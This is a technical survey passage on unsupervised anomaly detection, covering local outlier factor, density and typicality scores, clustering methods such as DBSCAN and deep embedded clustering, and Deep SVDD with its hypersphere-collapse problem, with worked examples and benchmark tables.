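The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and three colleagues proposed in 2000, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It has four steps:

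1. For each point, find the k nearest neighbours and note the distance to the k-th.
2. Define the reachability distance from a point A to a neighbour B as the actual distance between them or B's own k-th neighbour distance, whichever is larger. This evens out small random differences among points that are all close to B.
3. Average A's reachability distances to its neighbours. The inverse of this average is A's local density.
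4. Divide the average local density of A's neighbours by A's own.

A result near 1 means A is about as crowded as its surroundings, and a result well above 1 means A is much more isolated than its neighbours.

Suppose six terraced houses sold for £300,000, £301,000 and so on up to £305,000, a seventh sold for £330,000, and four villas sold for £900,000, £1.1 million, £1.3 million and £1.5 million. With k = 2:

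| Sale | Average distance to two nearest neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Terraced houses from £300,000 to £305,000 | £1,000 to £1,500 | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| Terraced house at £330,000 | £25,500 | 17 |
| Villas | £200,000 to £300,000 | 1 |

All four villas look more anomalous than the £330,000 house when measured by plain distance. LOF flags only the house, because the local density at its two neighbours is 17 times its own.

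LOF has no general threshold for identifying outliers, and a value of 2 may indicate an outlier in one data set but be ordinary in another. The choice of k determines which clustered anomalies it can find. Sixty bottles with the same crooked label are one another's nearest neighbours, so with k = 20 each has an LOF of about 1 and appears normal. LOF also has to keep the training data and search them for every new input, while a mixture needs only a few centres and covariances.

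### A crowded code can hide a strange input

An input can have low density while its code has high density, because different inputs can share a code. The toy encoder gives the code 3 to every pair of numbers whose average is 3, including (1, 5) and (−94, 100). The density at code 3 is the sum of the densities of all those pairs, and nearly all of it comes from pairs near (3, 3). Every other pair with an average of 3 gets the same low energy as (3, 3).

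Recovering the density of an input requires two corrections. The first accounts for how far the input lies from the decoder's outputs, which is roughly what the reconstruction error measures. The second accounts for stretching, because where the decoder spreads a small range of codes over a large range of outputs, the same number of inputs is spread more thinly. Škvára and colleagues tested a score for variational autoencoders that includes both corrections. In theory it approximates the density better than the reconstruction error alone, but it did not do well on their tabular data, so a better approximation is apparently not always a better detector. It was also slow, taking 57 seconds on average to score a data set, compared with 0.15 seconds for the ordinary reconstruction error.

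Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, found that out-of-distribution inputs mostly land in "holes", empty regions of a variational autoencoder's code space. So did adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. A density term should work well in such cases, and it should also catch the non-digit that Bouman and Heskes built from a code away from their training digits. But it may miss the exceptions that land among normal codes. The finding also may not hold for plain autoencoders, because training a variational autoencoder shapes its code space in a way that training a plain one does not.

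### Density depends on the coordinates

The problems so far concern estimating density. Even a perfect estimate would leave a problem with the definition, because a point's density depends on the scale used to measure it.

Which of two values counts as more anomalous can depend on the scale used to record them, even when each scale can be converted into the other without loss. If the logarithm of a quantity x follows the standard normal distribution, as it roughly does for incomes and concentrations after suitable scaling, the density of x is 0.658 at x = 0.368 and 0.399 at x = 1, so 1 is the more anomalous value. If the same data are recorded as z = log x, the two values become −1 and 0, with densities of 0.242 and 0.399, so the value originally recorded as 0.368 is now the more anomalous.

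The reversal happens because a density is probability per unit of length, and taking logarithms changes the units by a different amount at each point. The rule for converting is

p(z) = p(x) · |dx/dz|,

and here dx/dz = x. Multiplying 0.658 by 0.368 gives 0.242, while multiplying 0.399 by 1 changes nothing.

Turning the density into a probability, as Hyndman and colleagues do, does not help. If their rule flags the sparsest 5%, two other values get opposite verdicts on the two scales:

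| Value of x | Share at least as sparse, original scale | Share at least as sparse, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39, passed | 0.02, flagged |
| 6 | 0.04, flagged | 0.07, passed |

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) turned this observation into a general objection. They argue that, with unlimited data, reversibly re-encoding the data should not change whether an input counts as an anomaly, and that no rule based on density alone meets this requirement. A re-encoding can even make the density completely flat. In the example, replacing each x by the share of the distribution that lies below it spreads the new values evenly between 0 and 1. Every point then has a density of 1, so even a perfect density model cannot rank one point as more anomalous than another.

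One reply is that people choose coordinates for a reason. A chemist who records acidity as pH has decided that ratios of concentrations matter more than differences, and an anomaly detector should use the same scale. This argument seems right for a table with a few meaningful columns. It is less convincing for pixels, which nobody chose with anomalies in mind, and it hardly applies to a latent code, whose coordinates are a by-product of training.

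Another reply is to compare p with a second density q that describes inputs in general. Re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio p(x)/q(x) stays the same. But the user has to choose q, which amounts to specifying how anomalies are distributed. Using p alone is the special case where q is constant in whatever coordinates the data came in.

LOF also depends on the choice of coordinates, but often less. A smooth change of scale stretches a point's surroundings and those of its close neighbours by nearly the same factor, so the effect mostly cancels. In the house-price example, taking logarithms changes the LOF of the house at £330,000 only from 17 to 16.3.

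### The densest point can be atypical

In high dimensions, normal data may almost never occur where their density is highest. For example, an image of television static might have 1,000 pixels, with each pixel drawn independently from the standard bell curve and 0 representing mid-grey. The density is highest at a blank grey screen, where every pixel is 0, and is about 10²¹⁷ times as high there as at a typical image. But a typical image is about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 away from the blank screen, and practically all images are between 29 and 34 away.

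Density falls with distance from the centre, but the volume at a given distance grows much faster at first. The probability of finding an image at distance r is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹ · exp(−r²/2), which peaks near 31.6. A rule that flags only low density rates the blank screen, which is at the centre, as the most normal image, although it would surely raise suspicion of a different mechanism, which is Hawkins's criterion for an outlier.

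A typicality test flags inputs whose −log p(x) is far from the average for normal data, in either direction. It flags the blank screen but misses an image with one pixel at 31.6 and all the others at 0. That image has the same density as typical static, even though the one pixel is 31.6 standard deviations from the mean. The test also still depends on the choice of coordinates, because it uses only the density.

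### Generative models that prefer unfamiliar images

These worries became practical in 2019, when Nalisnick and colleagues tested deep generative models, which learn the density of their training images. Many expected such models to give low density to unfamiliar images. One of the models was Glow, a normalising flow. The layers of a flow are reversible, so it can compute an input's density exactly, including the correction for stretching that an autoencoder's code lacks. The results below are in bits per pixel value, where lower means higher density.

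| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |
| Clothing | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference in the first row comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A threshold on density would have flagged the photographs and passed the house numbers. Variational autoencoders and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers gave photographs a lower density.

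Nalisnick and colleagues pointed out that the house numbers have a similar average colour to the photographs but vary less around it. If the model has learned a bell curve with variance 4 for a single pixel, unfamiliar values with the same mean and variance 1 will, on average, lie closer to the peak than the training values do and have a higher density. Lowering the contrast of an image also raised its density.

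Several later papers attribute the problem to such low-level statistics. Serrà and colleagues (2020) found that density tracks how well an image compresses, so smooth, simple images get high density whatever they show. Ren and colleagues (2019) used a ratio of the kind described above, with q learned from noisy copies of the training images so that it captures mainly the background. This raised the AUROC for clothing against digits from 0.089 to 0.994. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) found that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and that they detect unfamiliar images much better when given features from a pretrained classifier.

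Škvára and colleagues draw a related distinction between *statistical* and *semantic* anomalies. If most pictures of birds have sky behind them, a picture of a bird on grass is a statistical anomaly because most of its pixels are unusual. A picture of an aeroplane in the sky is a semantic anomaly because its subject is not a bird, though most of its pixels are ordinary. Most of the detectors they tried failed on semantic anomalies. Even when they used known anomalies to choose the settings, the best AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.72. A density over pixels gives a small object little weight, and the detector cannot learn from the data that the bird matters more than the sky.

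Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typicality as an explanation in a second paper in 2019. Images of house numbers might, like the blank screen in the static example, lie in a region of high density from which the model would almost never draw a sample. This fits with Glow not generating images of house numbers. However, their test used small groups of images, and a detector often has to judge one image at a time.

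Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead blame estimation error. They argue that the true distribution of the photographs gives almost no density to house numbers, and that the models have learned it wrongly. Yoon and colleagues' normalised autoencoder offers some support, because it also learns a density over the pixels of CIFAR-10 but detects house numbers well. Defining anomalies by low density over pixels therefore doesn't make the failure inevitable. Still, nobody knows the true density of photographs, and two models can assign similar densities to the training images but different densities everywhere else.

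Kamkari and colleagues (2024) showed how a model can assign high density to unfamiliar images yet never generate them. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they occupy a tiny volume of the space. A region with a density of one million but a volume of one trillionth has a total probability of one in a million. They therefore estimate the number of directions in which the model's distribution varies around an input, and treat high density as evidence that the input is normal only if this number is also high.

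By 2025 and 2026, few researchers defended the raw density of pixels as an anomaly score, but there was still disagreement about why it fails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) extends its criticism of classifiers to generative models, which it finds have their own fundamental limits. Glazunov still uses generative models, but scores inputs by how uncertain the model is about them and by whether their codes fall into holes in the latent space. Hyndman and colleagues still defined an anomaly by its density in 2026. Their definition is compatible with the rejection of pixel density if density is a reasonable way to define anomalies in coordinates chosen for a purpose but a poor one in pixels.

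## The cluster hypothesis: anomalies belong to no group

Under the cluster hypothesis, normal data form groups, and an anomaly belongs to none of them. These groups can be sparse, so the villas in the house-price example are normal however widely their prices vary, even where a density threshold would flag them.

The cluster hypothesis also differs from measuring distance to a single centre. Suppose an encoder produces one-number codes, and equal numbers of normal codes gather around 0 and around 10. Their overall centre is 5, so a code of 5 is at distance zero and counts as normal, although it lies in the gap between the groups. Li and colleagues blur this distinction in AutoOD, where they describe the centroid hypothesis using the "closest cluster centroid" but give a formula with only one centre.

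### DBSCAN leaves some points out

Many clustering methods put every point in a group. K-means, for example, places K centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. DBSCAN, which Martin Ester and three colleagues proposed in 1996, can leave points unassigned. The user sets a radius ε and a minimum count, minPts, and the method then works as follows:

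1. A point is a core point if at least minPts points, including itself, lie within ε of it.
2. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same group, so a group can grow along a chain of them into any shape.
3. Other points within ε of a core point join its group as edge points.
4. All remaining points are noise, which makes them anomalies under the cluster hypothesis.

The earlier example had six terraced houses that sold for £300,000 to £305,000, a seventh at £330,000, and four villas at £900,000, £1.1 million, £1.3 million and £1.5 million. With minPts = 3 and a radius ε of £2,000, the six terraced houses form a group and the seventh is noise, but so are all four villas. With ε = £200,000, the villas form a group, but the seventh house joins the other terraces. No radius both groups the villas and leaves out the seventh house, because the villas need at least £200,000 and the seventh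 house stays out only below £25,000. DBSCAN uses a single density threshold, so, like the density hypothesis, it has trouble with groups of unequal density. HDBSCAN, a successor from 2013, builds a hierarchy of groups instead.

DBSCAN doesn't need the number of groups in advance, but its all-or-nothing assignments give a neural network no gradient to learn from. Deep clustering methods use degrees of membership instead.

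### Deep embedded clustering

AutoOD takes its cluster term from *Deep Clustering with Convolutional Autoencoders*, but the loss originated in deep embedded clustering (DEC). *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis* (Xie, Girshick and Farhadi, 2015) introduced DEC, which has five steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on reconstruction alone, and run k-means on the codes to place K centres μ₁, …, μ_K.
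2. Give each code zᵢ a degree of membership in each group j:

   qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖zᵢ − μⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ (1 + ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²)⁻¹.

   The numerator comes from Student's t-distribution. It is 1 at the centre and falls off slowly with distance. The denominator makes each code's memberships add up to 1.
3. Compute a sharper target for each membership:

   pᵢⱼ = (qᵢⱼ² / fⱼ) / Σₖ (qᵢₖ² / fₖ),

   where fⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ is the total membership of group j.
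4. Adjust the encoder and the centres to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between targets and memberships,

   KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

   which is zero when they agree.
5. Recompute the memberships and targets and repeat, until fewer than 0.1% of the points change groups.

Squaring favours the larger membership. With two groups of equal size, memberships of (0.6, 0.4) get a target of (0.69, 0.31). Dividing by group size keeps large groups from absorbing all the codes. If the first group were three times as large as the second, the target would be (0.43, 0.57), and training would move the code towards the smaller group.

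The network trains on its own group assignments, so the method works only if the confident ones are mostly correct. To check this, Xie and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by how strongly the network assigned them to one group. The images with high membership were typical 5s. Further down the list the images became ambiguous, and eventually an 8 appeared.

The pull on a code towards each centre is proportional to p − q. A code split evenly between two equal groups is therefore not pulled towards either, and Guo and colleagues warn that DEC is not guaranteed to move codes near a boundary to the correct group. DEC also discards the decoder after the first stage, whereas Guo and colleagues keep it and train on both losses. They recompute the targets only every 140 training steps on the digits, because changing them at every step would make training unstable.

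All these methods were designed to sort data into groups. Xie and colleagues tested DEC by measuring how many digits, photographs and news stories it put in the right group, and they did not test it on anomaly detection. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) still uses DEC this way, to group bursts of noise from a gravitational-wave detector.

### The clustering loss as an anomaly score

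The KL term measures how much the sharpening step changes an input's group memberships. Sharpening leaves an even split unchanged, so with two equal groups, memberships of (0.5, 0.5) contribute exactly 0, while (0.9, 0.1) contributes about 0.066 and (0.99, 0.01) about 0.009. A completely ambiguous code therefore gets a lower anomaly score than a confident member of a group, whereas a term that measured membership would be highest for a code that belonged to no group.

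The table applies the formula to the encoder with equal groups centred on 0 and 10.

| Code | Memberships | Share of the KL loss | 1 minus the largest membership | Distance to the nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, at a centre | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.081 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 5, in the gap | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 100, far from both | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 90 |

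The KL loss ranks the two codes that belong to neither group as the most normal. Subtracting the largest membership from 1 fixes the worst of this but still ranks 100 as less anomalous than 5, because memberships must add up to 1 and so cannot show that a code belongs to no group. Student's t-distribution splits a very distant code almost evenly between the groups, whereas memberships based on bell curves of equal width would assign 100 to the group around 10 with near certainty.

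The result for ambiguous codes depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If one group is nine times as large as the other, an even split contributes 0.37, and memberships of (0.9, 0.1) contribute zero instead. The score of a code in the gap then depends more on how many normal inputs lie on each side than on how far away they are. Changing the exponent does not help either. *RDEC* (2018), a variant of DEC for groups of unequal size, replaces the square with a general power s, but an even split between equal groups stays even under any power.

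AutoOD's search nevertheless selected the cluster hypothesis for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and the resulting detectors separated clothing from other kinds of image almost perfectly. This does not necessarily mean that the KL term is a good score. With two equal groups, the term never exceeds about 0.082, so the reconstruction distance probably determined most of the ranking in AutoOD's unweighted sum, and the KL term mattered mainly through its effect on training.

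### Distance to the nearest group

The distance from a code to the nearest centre is a better score for this hypothesis, and it ranks all four codes in the table correctly. If groups differ in width, the distance should be measured in standard deviations of the group. The terraced houses at £330,000 and £303,000 are 6.7 and 3 standard deviations from the centres of their nearest groups, while a villa at £1.2 million is 2 from the centre of its own. A threshold of 2.5 flags both terraced houses but not the villa, which no threshold on density could do.

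Aytekin, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with l2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations*, tested a score of this kind on handwritten digits. They treated one digit as the anomaly and left a tenth of its images in the training set, so anomalies made up about 1% of the training data. Their autoencoder scales every code to length 1, so codes differ only in direction. After training, they ran k-means with nine centres and scored each test image by its cosine similarity to the closest centre.

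| Anomalous digit | Reconstruction error | Nearest centre, codes not scaled | Nearest centre, codes scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.887 | 0.967 |
| 4 | 0.715 | 0.499 | 0.783 |
| 7 | 0.577 | 0.742 | 0.910 |
| 9 | 0.514 | 0.894 | 0.750 |
| Average of all ten | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The figures are AUROCs. The reconstruction errors come from networks that also scaled their codes, so the first and last columns compare two scores under the same training. The improvement from 0.67 to 0.91 is therefore good evidence that the score itself is better. The digit 1 improves most because its codes lie away from those of the other digits, even though autoencoders reconstruct it well.

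Scaling the codes makes any two that point in the same direction identical, so the score cannot detect an input whose code is unusual only in its length. Aytekin and colleagues also assumed they knew the number of normal groups, which users often don't know in practice.

### When the groups are wrong

Xie and colleagues found that the digits cluster best into nine groups, not ten, because people write 4s and 9s so similarly that DEC merges them. This is a minor flaw for clustering, but in anomaly detection, if 9 is the anomaly, its codes can fall inside the group of 4s and look normal. In Aytekin and colleagues' results, 4 and 9 were indeed the hardest digits to detect with scaled codes.

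Too few centres cause similar misses. If the groups at 0 and 10 share one centre, a code of 5, in the gap between them, is scored as the most normal. If there are too many centres, a spare one may settle on a cluster of anomalies. Xie and colleagues suggest choosing the number by comparing the loss on training data with the loss on held-out data. On the digits, the ratio of training loss to held-out loss dropped sharply when they went from nine groups to ten, a sign of overfitting. This method needs no labels, but it counts any groups of anomalies in the data along with the normal groups.

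Li and colleagues name clustered anomalies as the main weakness of the cluster hypothesis. The sixty bottles with the same crooked label form a tight group, so DBSCAN with minPts = 20 would classify them as normal. Setting minPts above 60 would label them as noise, along with any legitimate group of sixty or fewer. If the factory also fills sixty bottles for a limited edition, the shape and size of the two groups don't show which one is faulty.

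Rare normal groups can also be mistaken for anomalies when they are too small to attract a centre. Suppose 500 normal codes lie around 0, 490 around 10 and ten around 14. K-means with two centres puts the second at about 10.1, so the rare codes are 3.9 away from it, while an anomaly at 7 is only 3.1 away. Even a third centre may not help. If the large groups have a standard deviation of 1, splitting one of them in two reduces the total squared distance by about 320, while giving the rare group its own centre reduces it by only about 160, so the split is the better solution under the k-means objective. DEC starts from k-means and improves on that starting point, but it also does worse when some groups are rare. When Xie and colleagues kept only a tenth as many images of the rarest digit as of the most common, DEC grouped 70% of the images correctly, compared with 85% when the digits were almost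 equally common.

The data may also have no groups. If normal codes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, k-means with two centres puts them at 2.5 and 7.5. The KL loss then pulls codes towards these centres and can open a gap around 5 that the normal data didn't have. A new normal input whose code lands in the gap would look like an anomaly. Training can also push together codes that should stay apart. In Guo and colleagues' plots of digit codes, two groups mixed completely under the KL loss alone but remained partly separable with the reconstruction loss added. Anomalies pass through the same encoder, and the loss has no term that keeps their codes away from the centres.

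### Clustering to select the training data

Clustering can also help a detector whose score has no cluster term. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021; a different team from AutoOD's) introduces DUAD, a method that uses clustering to clean contaminated training data. DUAD clusters the data, selects a subset that is probably normal, and trains an autoencoder on it. It then clusters again using what the autoencoder has learned, and continues to alternate between clustering and training. The final anomaly score is the reconstruction error.

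DUAD assumes that anomalies vary more than normal data, so it keeps the clusters with low variance, as *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) describes. In the house-price example, this rule would keep the terraces and might discard the villas. It would also keep the sixty crooked labels.

Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, added known attacks to the training data of several detectors, including DUAD and a plain autoencoder. These are the average F1 scores over 20 runs:

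| Data set | Autoencoder, clean | DUAD, clean | Autoencoder, 12% attacks | DUAD, 12% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

On NSL-KDD, the attacks had almost no effect on DUAD, but it did slightly worse than the plain autoencoder on clean data, perhaps because it had discarded some useful normal examples. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the most recent and realistic of the three, its advantage at 12% was smaller than the variation between runs. Software that sends thousands of nearly identical requests would produce the kind of low-variance cluster that DUAD keeps, but Nkashama and colleagues' scores do not show whether this happened.

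### Many unequal groups

A factory or a water plant has many normal modes of operation, such as idling, starting up and running at full load, but spends most of its time in a few of them. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) presents a detector for such systems called LatAD. It jointly learns the codes and a Gaussian mixture over them, with one component for each mode. An ordinary mixture adds log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the energy of even the most typical code in a mode that takes up a thousandth of the record. One part of LatAD's score therefore compares each code only with its nearest component and ignores how common that component is, so that a start-up doesn't count as a fault merely because it is rare.

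Apartsin and Aperstein tested LatAD on attacks against two water systems and an industrial control system. They reported results separately for attacks that a simple limit on each sensor would miss. On the control system, LatAD's AUROC for these harder attacks was 0.849, 0.09 higher than the next-best method's. Two deep detectors based on reconstruction scored between 0.30 and 0.48 on such attacks.

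It is less clear that the groups themselves explain LatAD's results, because its best version also fits separate models to sets of related sensors so that a local fault stands out more. A standard criterion for the number of groups favoured 22 to 25, but on two of the three systems the groups overlapped heavily, with silhouette scores of 0.06 and 0.08 (1 means well separated and 0 means overlapping). The components therefore probably work more as parts of a density estimate than as distinct groups. LatAD also checks for codes that fall between modes, which is the clearest case of the cluster hypothesis. However, this check switches on only when normal codes are themselves hard to assign, and it did not switch on for any of the three data sets.

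## The centroid hypothesis: anomalies lie far from a centre

Under the centroid hypothesis, normal codes gather around one centre c, and an input is more anomalous the farther its code lies from c. This is the nearest-centre score of the cluster hypothesis with a single cluster. An ordinary autoencoder's normal codes need not form one cluster, because reconstruction training does not constrain where codes lie. Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD), which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore trains the encoder until normal codes roughly do so.

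The centroid hypothesis comes from SVDD, which David Tax and Robert Duin published in 2004. SVDD applies a fixed transformation to the data and finds the smallest ball that encloses most of the transformed data. It has to store some of the training examples, and the computation it needs grows at least with the square of the number of training examples. Deep SVDD instead learns the transformation with a neural network, and at test time it needs only the network's weights and the centre.

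### How Deep SVDD works

Training has three stages:

1. Train an autoencoder on normal data, then discard the decoder.
2. Pass training data through the encoder once and set c to the mean code. The centre stays there from now on.
3. Train the encoder further, to bring the codes closer to c.

For the last stage, Ruff and colleagues offer two losses. The one-class loss is the average squared distance to the centre,

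(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖²,

plus weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. The soft-boundary loss adds a ball of radius R and penalises only the codes outside it:

R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²),

again with weight decay. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls how many training codes stay outside. Suppose m of the n codes lie outside the ball. Increasing R² by a small amount δ adds δ to the loss and removes mδ/(νn) from the penalties, so a larger ball pays off as long as m exceeds νn. With 1,000 images and ν = 0.1, the ball stops growing once about 100 codes remain outside. Someone who expects 1% contamination can set ν to 0.01, although this fixes only how many inputs end up outside, and they need not be the anomalies.

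The anomaly score is the squared distance ‖f(x) − c‖². The soft-boundary version can subtract R² so that inputs outside the ball get positive scores.

The argument for this score resembles the one for reconstruction error. To bring all normal codes close together, the encoder must rely on what normal inputs share, and an anomaly that lacks those features should land elsewhere. But the training data contain no anomalies, and neither loss pushes anything away from the centre.

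### The 2018 experiments

Ruff and colleagues trained on one class of images at a time and used the other nine classes as anomalies. They also trained on 780 photographs of stop signs and tested on 270 ordinary signs and 20 adversarially altered ones. The table gives AUROCs, and those in the first two columns are averages over the ten choices of normal class.

| Detector | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 photographs | Altered stop signs |
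|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, one-class | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.803 |
| Deep SVDD, soft-boundary | 0.935 | 0.633 | 0.778 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.897 | 0.594 | 0.791 |
| SVDD | 0.913 | 0.648 | 0.675 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.869 | 0.649 | 0.605 |

Deep SVDD clearly improved on the autoencoder on the digits. The two had the same encoder architecture, and Deep SVDD started from the autoencoder's trained weights, so the gain comes from the further training and the new score together. On the photographs, Deep SVDD did no better on average than a kernel density estimate on PCA-compressed pixels, and with birds as the normal class it was close to chance (0.508). The density estimate did better on deer, frogs and trucks, whose pictures share an overall layout or colour, such as street below and sky above. Deep SVDD's lead over the autoencoder on stop signs, 0.012, is well within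 the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.03.

The simpler one-class loss did slightly better than the soft boundary throughout. Ruff and colleagues suggest this is because the training data were clean, so there was no reason to leave any of them outside the boundary.

### AutoOD's version of the centroid term

Li and colleagues adapt the soft-boundary loss for AutoOD as

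R² + Σᵢ max(0, ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²).

The formula uses one centre, not the closest of several as in their description.

The formula also lacks the factor 1/(νn), and this changes which ball is best. Increasing R² by a small δ adds δ to the formula's value and removes δ for each code outside the ball, so a larger ball lowers the value whenever two or more codes lie outside. If training adjusts R to minimise the formula, the ball grows until it holds all the training codes except perhaps one, including those of any anomalies in the training set.

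Almost every normal input then ties at 0 with any anomaly inside the ball, so only the reconstruction distance ranks them. This helps in the toy example of the autoencoder that averages pairs, with training codes from 0 to 10, a centre at 5 and R² = 25.

| Input | Reconstruction error | Squared distance to centre | Penalty beyond the ball | Error plus distance | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
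| (10, 10), normal | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| (1, 5), anomaly | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| (100, 100), anomaly | 0 | 9,025 | 9,000 | 9,025 | 9,000 |

Ordinary variation in the code adds no penalty, so both anomalies now score above the normal input without a weight to balance the two terms. However, an unusual code inside the ball is not detected unless the decoder also reconstructs the input badly.

### Hypersphere collapse

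To prevent hypersphere collapse, in which the network sends every input to c, Ruff and colleagues ban three things from the design:

- **A centre at zero, or one that training can move.** A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every input. If c is also zero, this network is optimal, and if c is free to move, training would probably bring the two together.
- **Bias terms.** A layer can set its weights to zero and let its bias produce the same output every time. Later layers can turn that output into c.
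- **Bounded activation functions.** A sigmoid unit levels off at 1. If one of its inputs is positive for every image, a large enough weight pushes the unit to nearly 1 for every image, and the next layer can use that 1 as a bias.

The bans work because, in a ReLU network with no bias terms or normalisation layers, doubling every input value doubles the code. If the network maps an image to a nonzero c, it maps the doubled image to 2c, so it cannot map every input to c.

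A ReLU network without biases can still map typical training images close to c. In the 1,000-pixel images of television static, the average absolute pixel value varies little from image to image, with a mean of about 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The network can compute this average, divide it by 0.80 and multiply c by the result. Typical static then lands within a few per cent of c, so the loss is almost zero. But the network has learned only the overall contrast of static, and would also classify a photograph with the same contrast as normal.

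### Penalties against collapse

The bans also have a drawback, because bias terms help networks learn useful features. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) restores the biases and tries two penalties instead.

One uses noise. An extra layer on top of the codes has to predict several yes-or-no labels for each image, and the labels are random and change at every training step. Nobody can predict them, but the attempt pulls codes apart in ever-changing directions. The other penalty applies when the codes in a batch vary too little:

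max(0, t − average variance of the codes),

where the threshold t starts at 0.1 and shrinks tenfold every three epochs.

In one test, Chong and colleagues trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and made anomalies by drawing random coloured strokes on the photographs. In another, they treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies.

| Version of Deep SVDD | AUROC, drawn strokes | AUROC, other classes |
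|---|---|---|
| Without biases | 0.857 | 0.679 |
| With biases, no penalty | 0.851 | 0.677 |
| With biases and noise | 0.913 | 0.686 |
| With biases and variance penalty | 0.860 | 0.676 |

Noise helped with the strokes, although results varied a lot between runs. Restoring the biases without any penalty did almost no harm, so the ban on biases seems to matter less in practice than in the proof. One reason may be that Chong and colleagues kept the epoch with the best validation performance. Half the validation images in the strokes test were anomalies, so choosing the epoch this way could avoid a collapsed network, but a user without known anomalies cannot do this.

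At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, every version collapsed, including the standard one without biases. This may be partly because Chong and colleagues adjust the penalty's weight during training so that the weighted penalty tends towards half the centroid loss. As the codes approach c, both terms go to zero, so collapse still lowers the total loss. They found that a fixed variance threshold could prevent collapse, but it badly hindered learning.

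### Reconstruction and labelled anomalies

Keeping the decoder also rules out complete collapse. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) lists several detectors that do this, including DASVDD, which trains on the centroid loss and the reconstruction error together. However, the encoder can still shrink all the codes while the decoder scales them back up. Uniform shrinking doesn't change which code is farthest from the centre, so it is harmless when distance is the whole score. When a detector adds the distance to a reconstruction error, though, shrinking gives the distance less weight.

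*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few labelled anomalies instead. For a code at distance r from the centre c, the loss is max(0, r² − R²) if the input is normal and max(0, R² + ρ² − r²) if it is a labelled anomaly. The training objective also favours a large margin ρ. If the network mapped every input to c, each labelled anomaly would have a loss of R² + ρ².

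This method also learns the centre and radius along with the rest of the network. For a feature vector z,

‖z − c‖² − R² = ‖z‖² + w·z + b, with w = −2c and b = ‖c‖² − R²,

so the last layer's weights encode the centre and its bias encodes the radius. A constraint keeps c at length 1, which rules out a centre at zero.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' network reached an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD. The Deep SVDD figures match those published in 2018 for every class, so Yang and colleagues apparently copied them. They trained their network on a tenth of the abnormal data and tested it on anomalies from the same classes. Most of the gain could therefore come from training on such anomalies, and the result is weak evidence of how well the network detects unfamiliar ones.

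### Longer training can make detection worse

A detector can lose accuracy well before it collapses. In *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization*, De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues (2026) trained Deep SVDD on six tabular datasets for 100 epochs. The AUROC peaked and then fell on all six, by 0.119 on thyroid records, 0.034 on one heart dataset and at most 0.019 on the others. The training loss keeps falling after the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

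If a continuous network reaches zero loss, every input in the region covered by the training distribution provably gets a score of zero. For Deep SVDD, which trains on clean data, this region contains only normal inputs. The proof does not cover anomalies outside it, but experiments suggest that the network often gives them nearly the same output as normal inputs.

Their remedy starts from a detector with no network. For an input q, it computes a weighted average q̂ of the training inputs, giving less weight to those farther from q, and the score is ‖q − q̂‖. This average always lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, so the score is at least the distance from q to the hull. The nearest point of the hull to the cold-store reading (40, 40) is (4, 4), so the reading's score is at least about 51.

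They then let a network add a correction shorter than a fixed length. In the Deep SVDD version, the network's output is

c + (q − q̂) + correction,

and the score is the length of what remains after subtracting c. The centre cancels, so the remedy prevents collapse by giving up the centroid hypothesis. The network may not add much either. Over 47 ADBench data sets, the version with a correction of up to 0.5 had a mean AUROC within 0.001 of the version without one.

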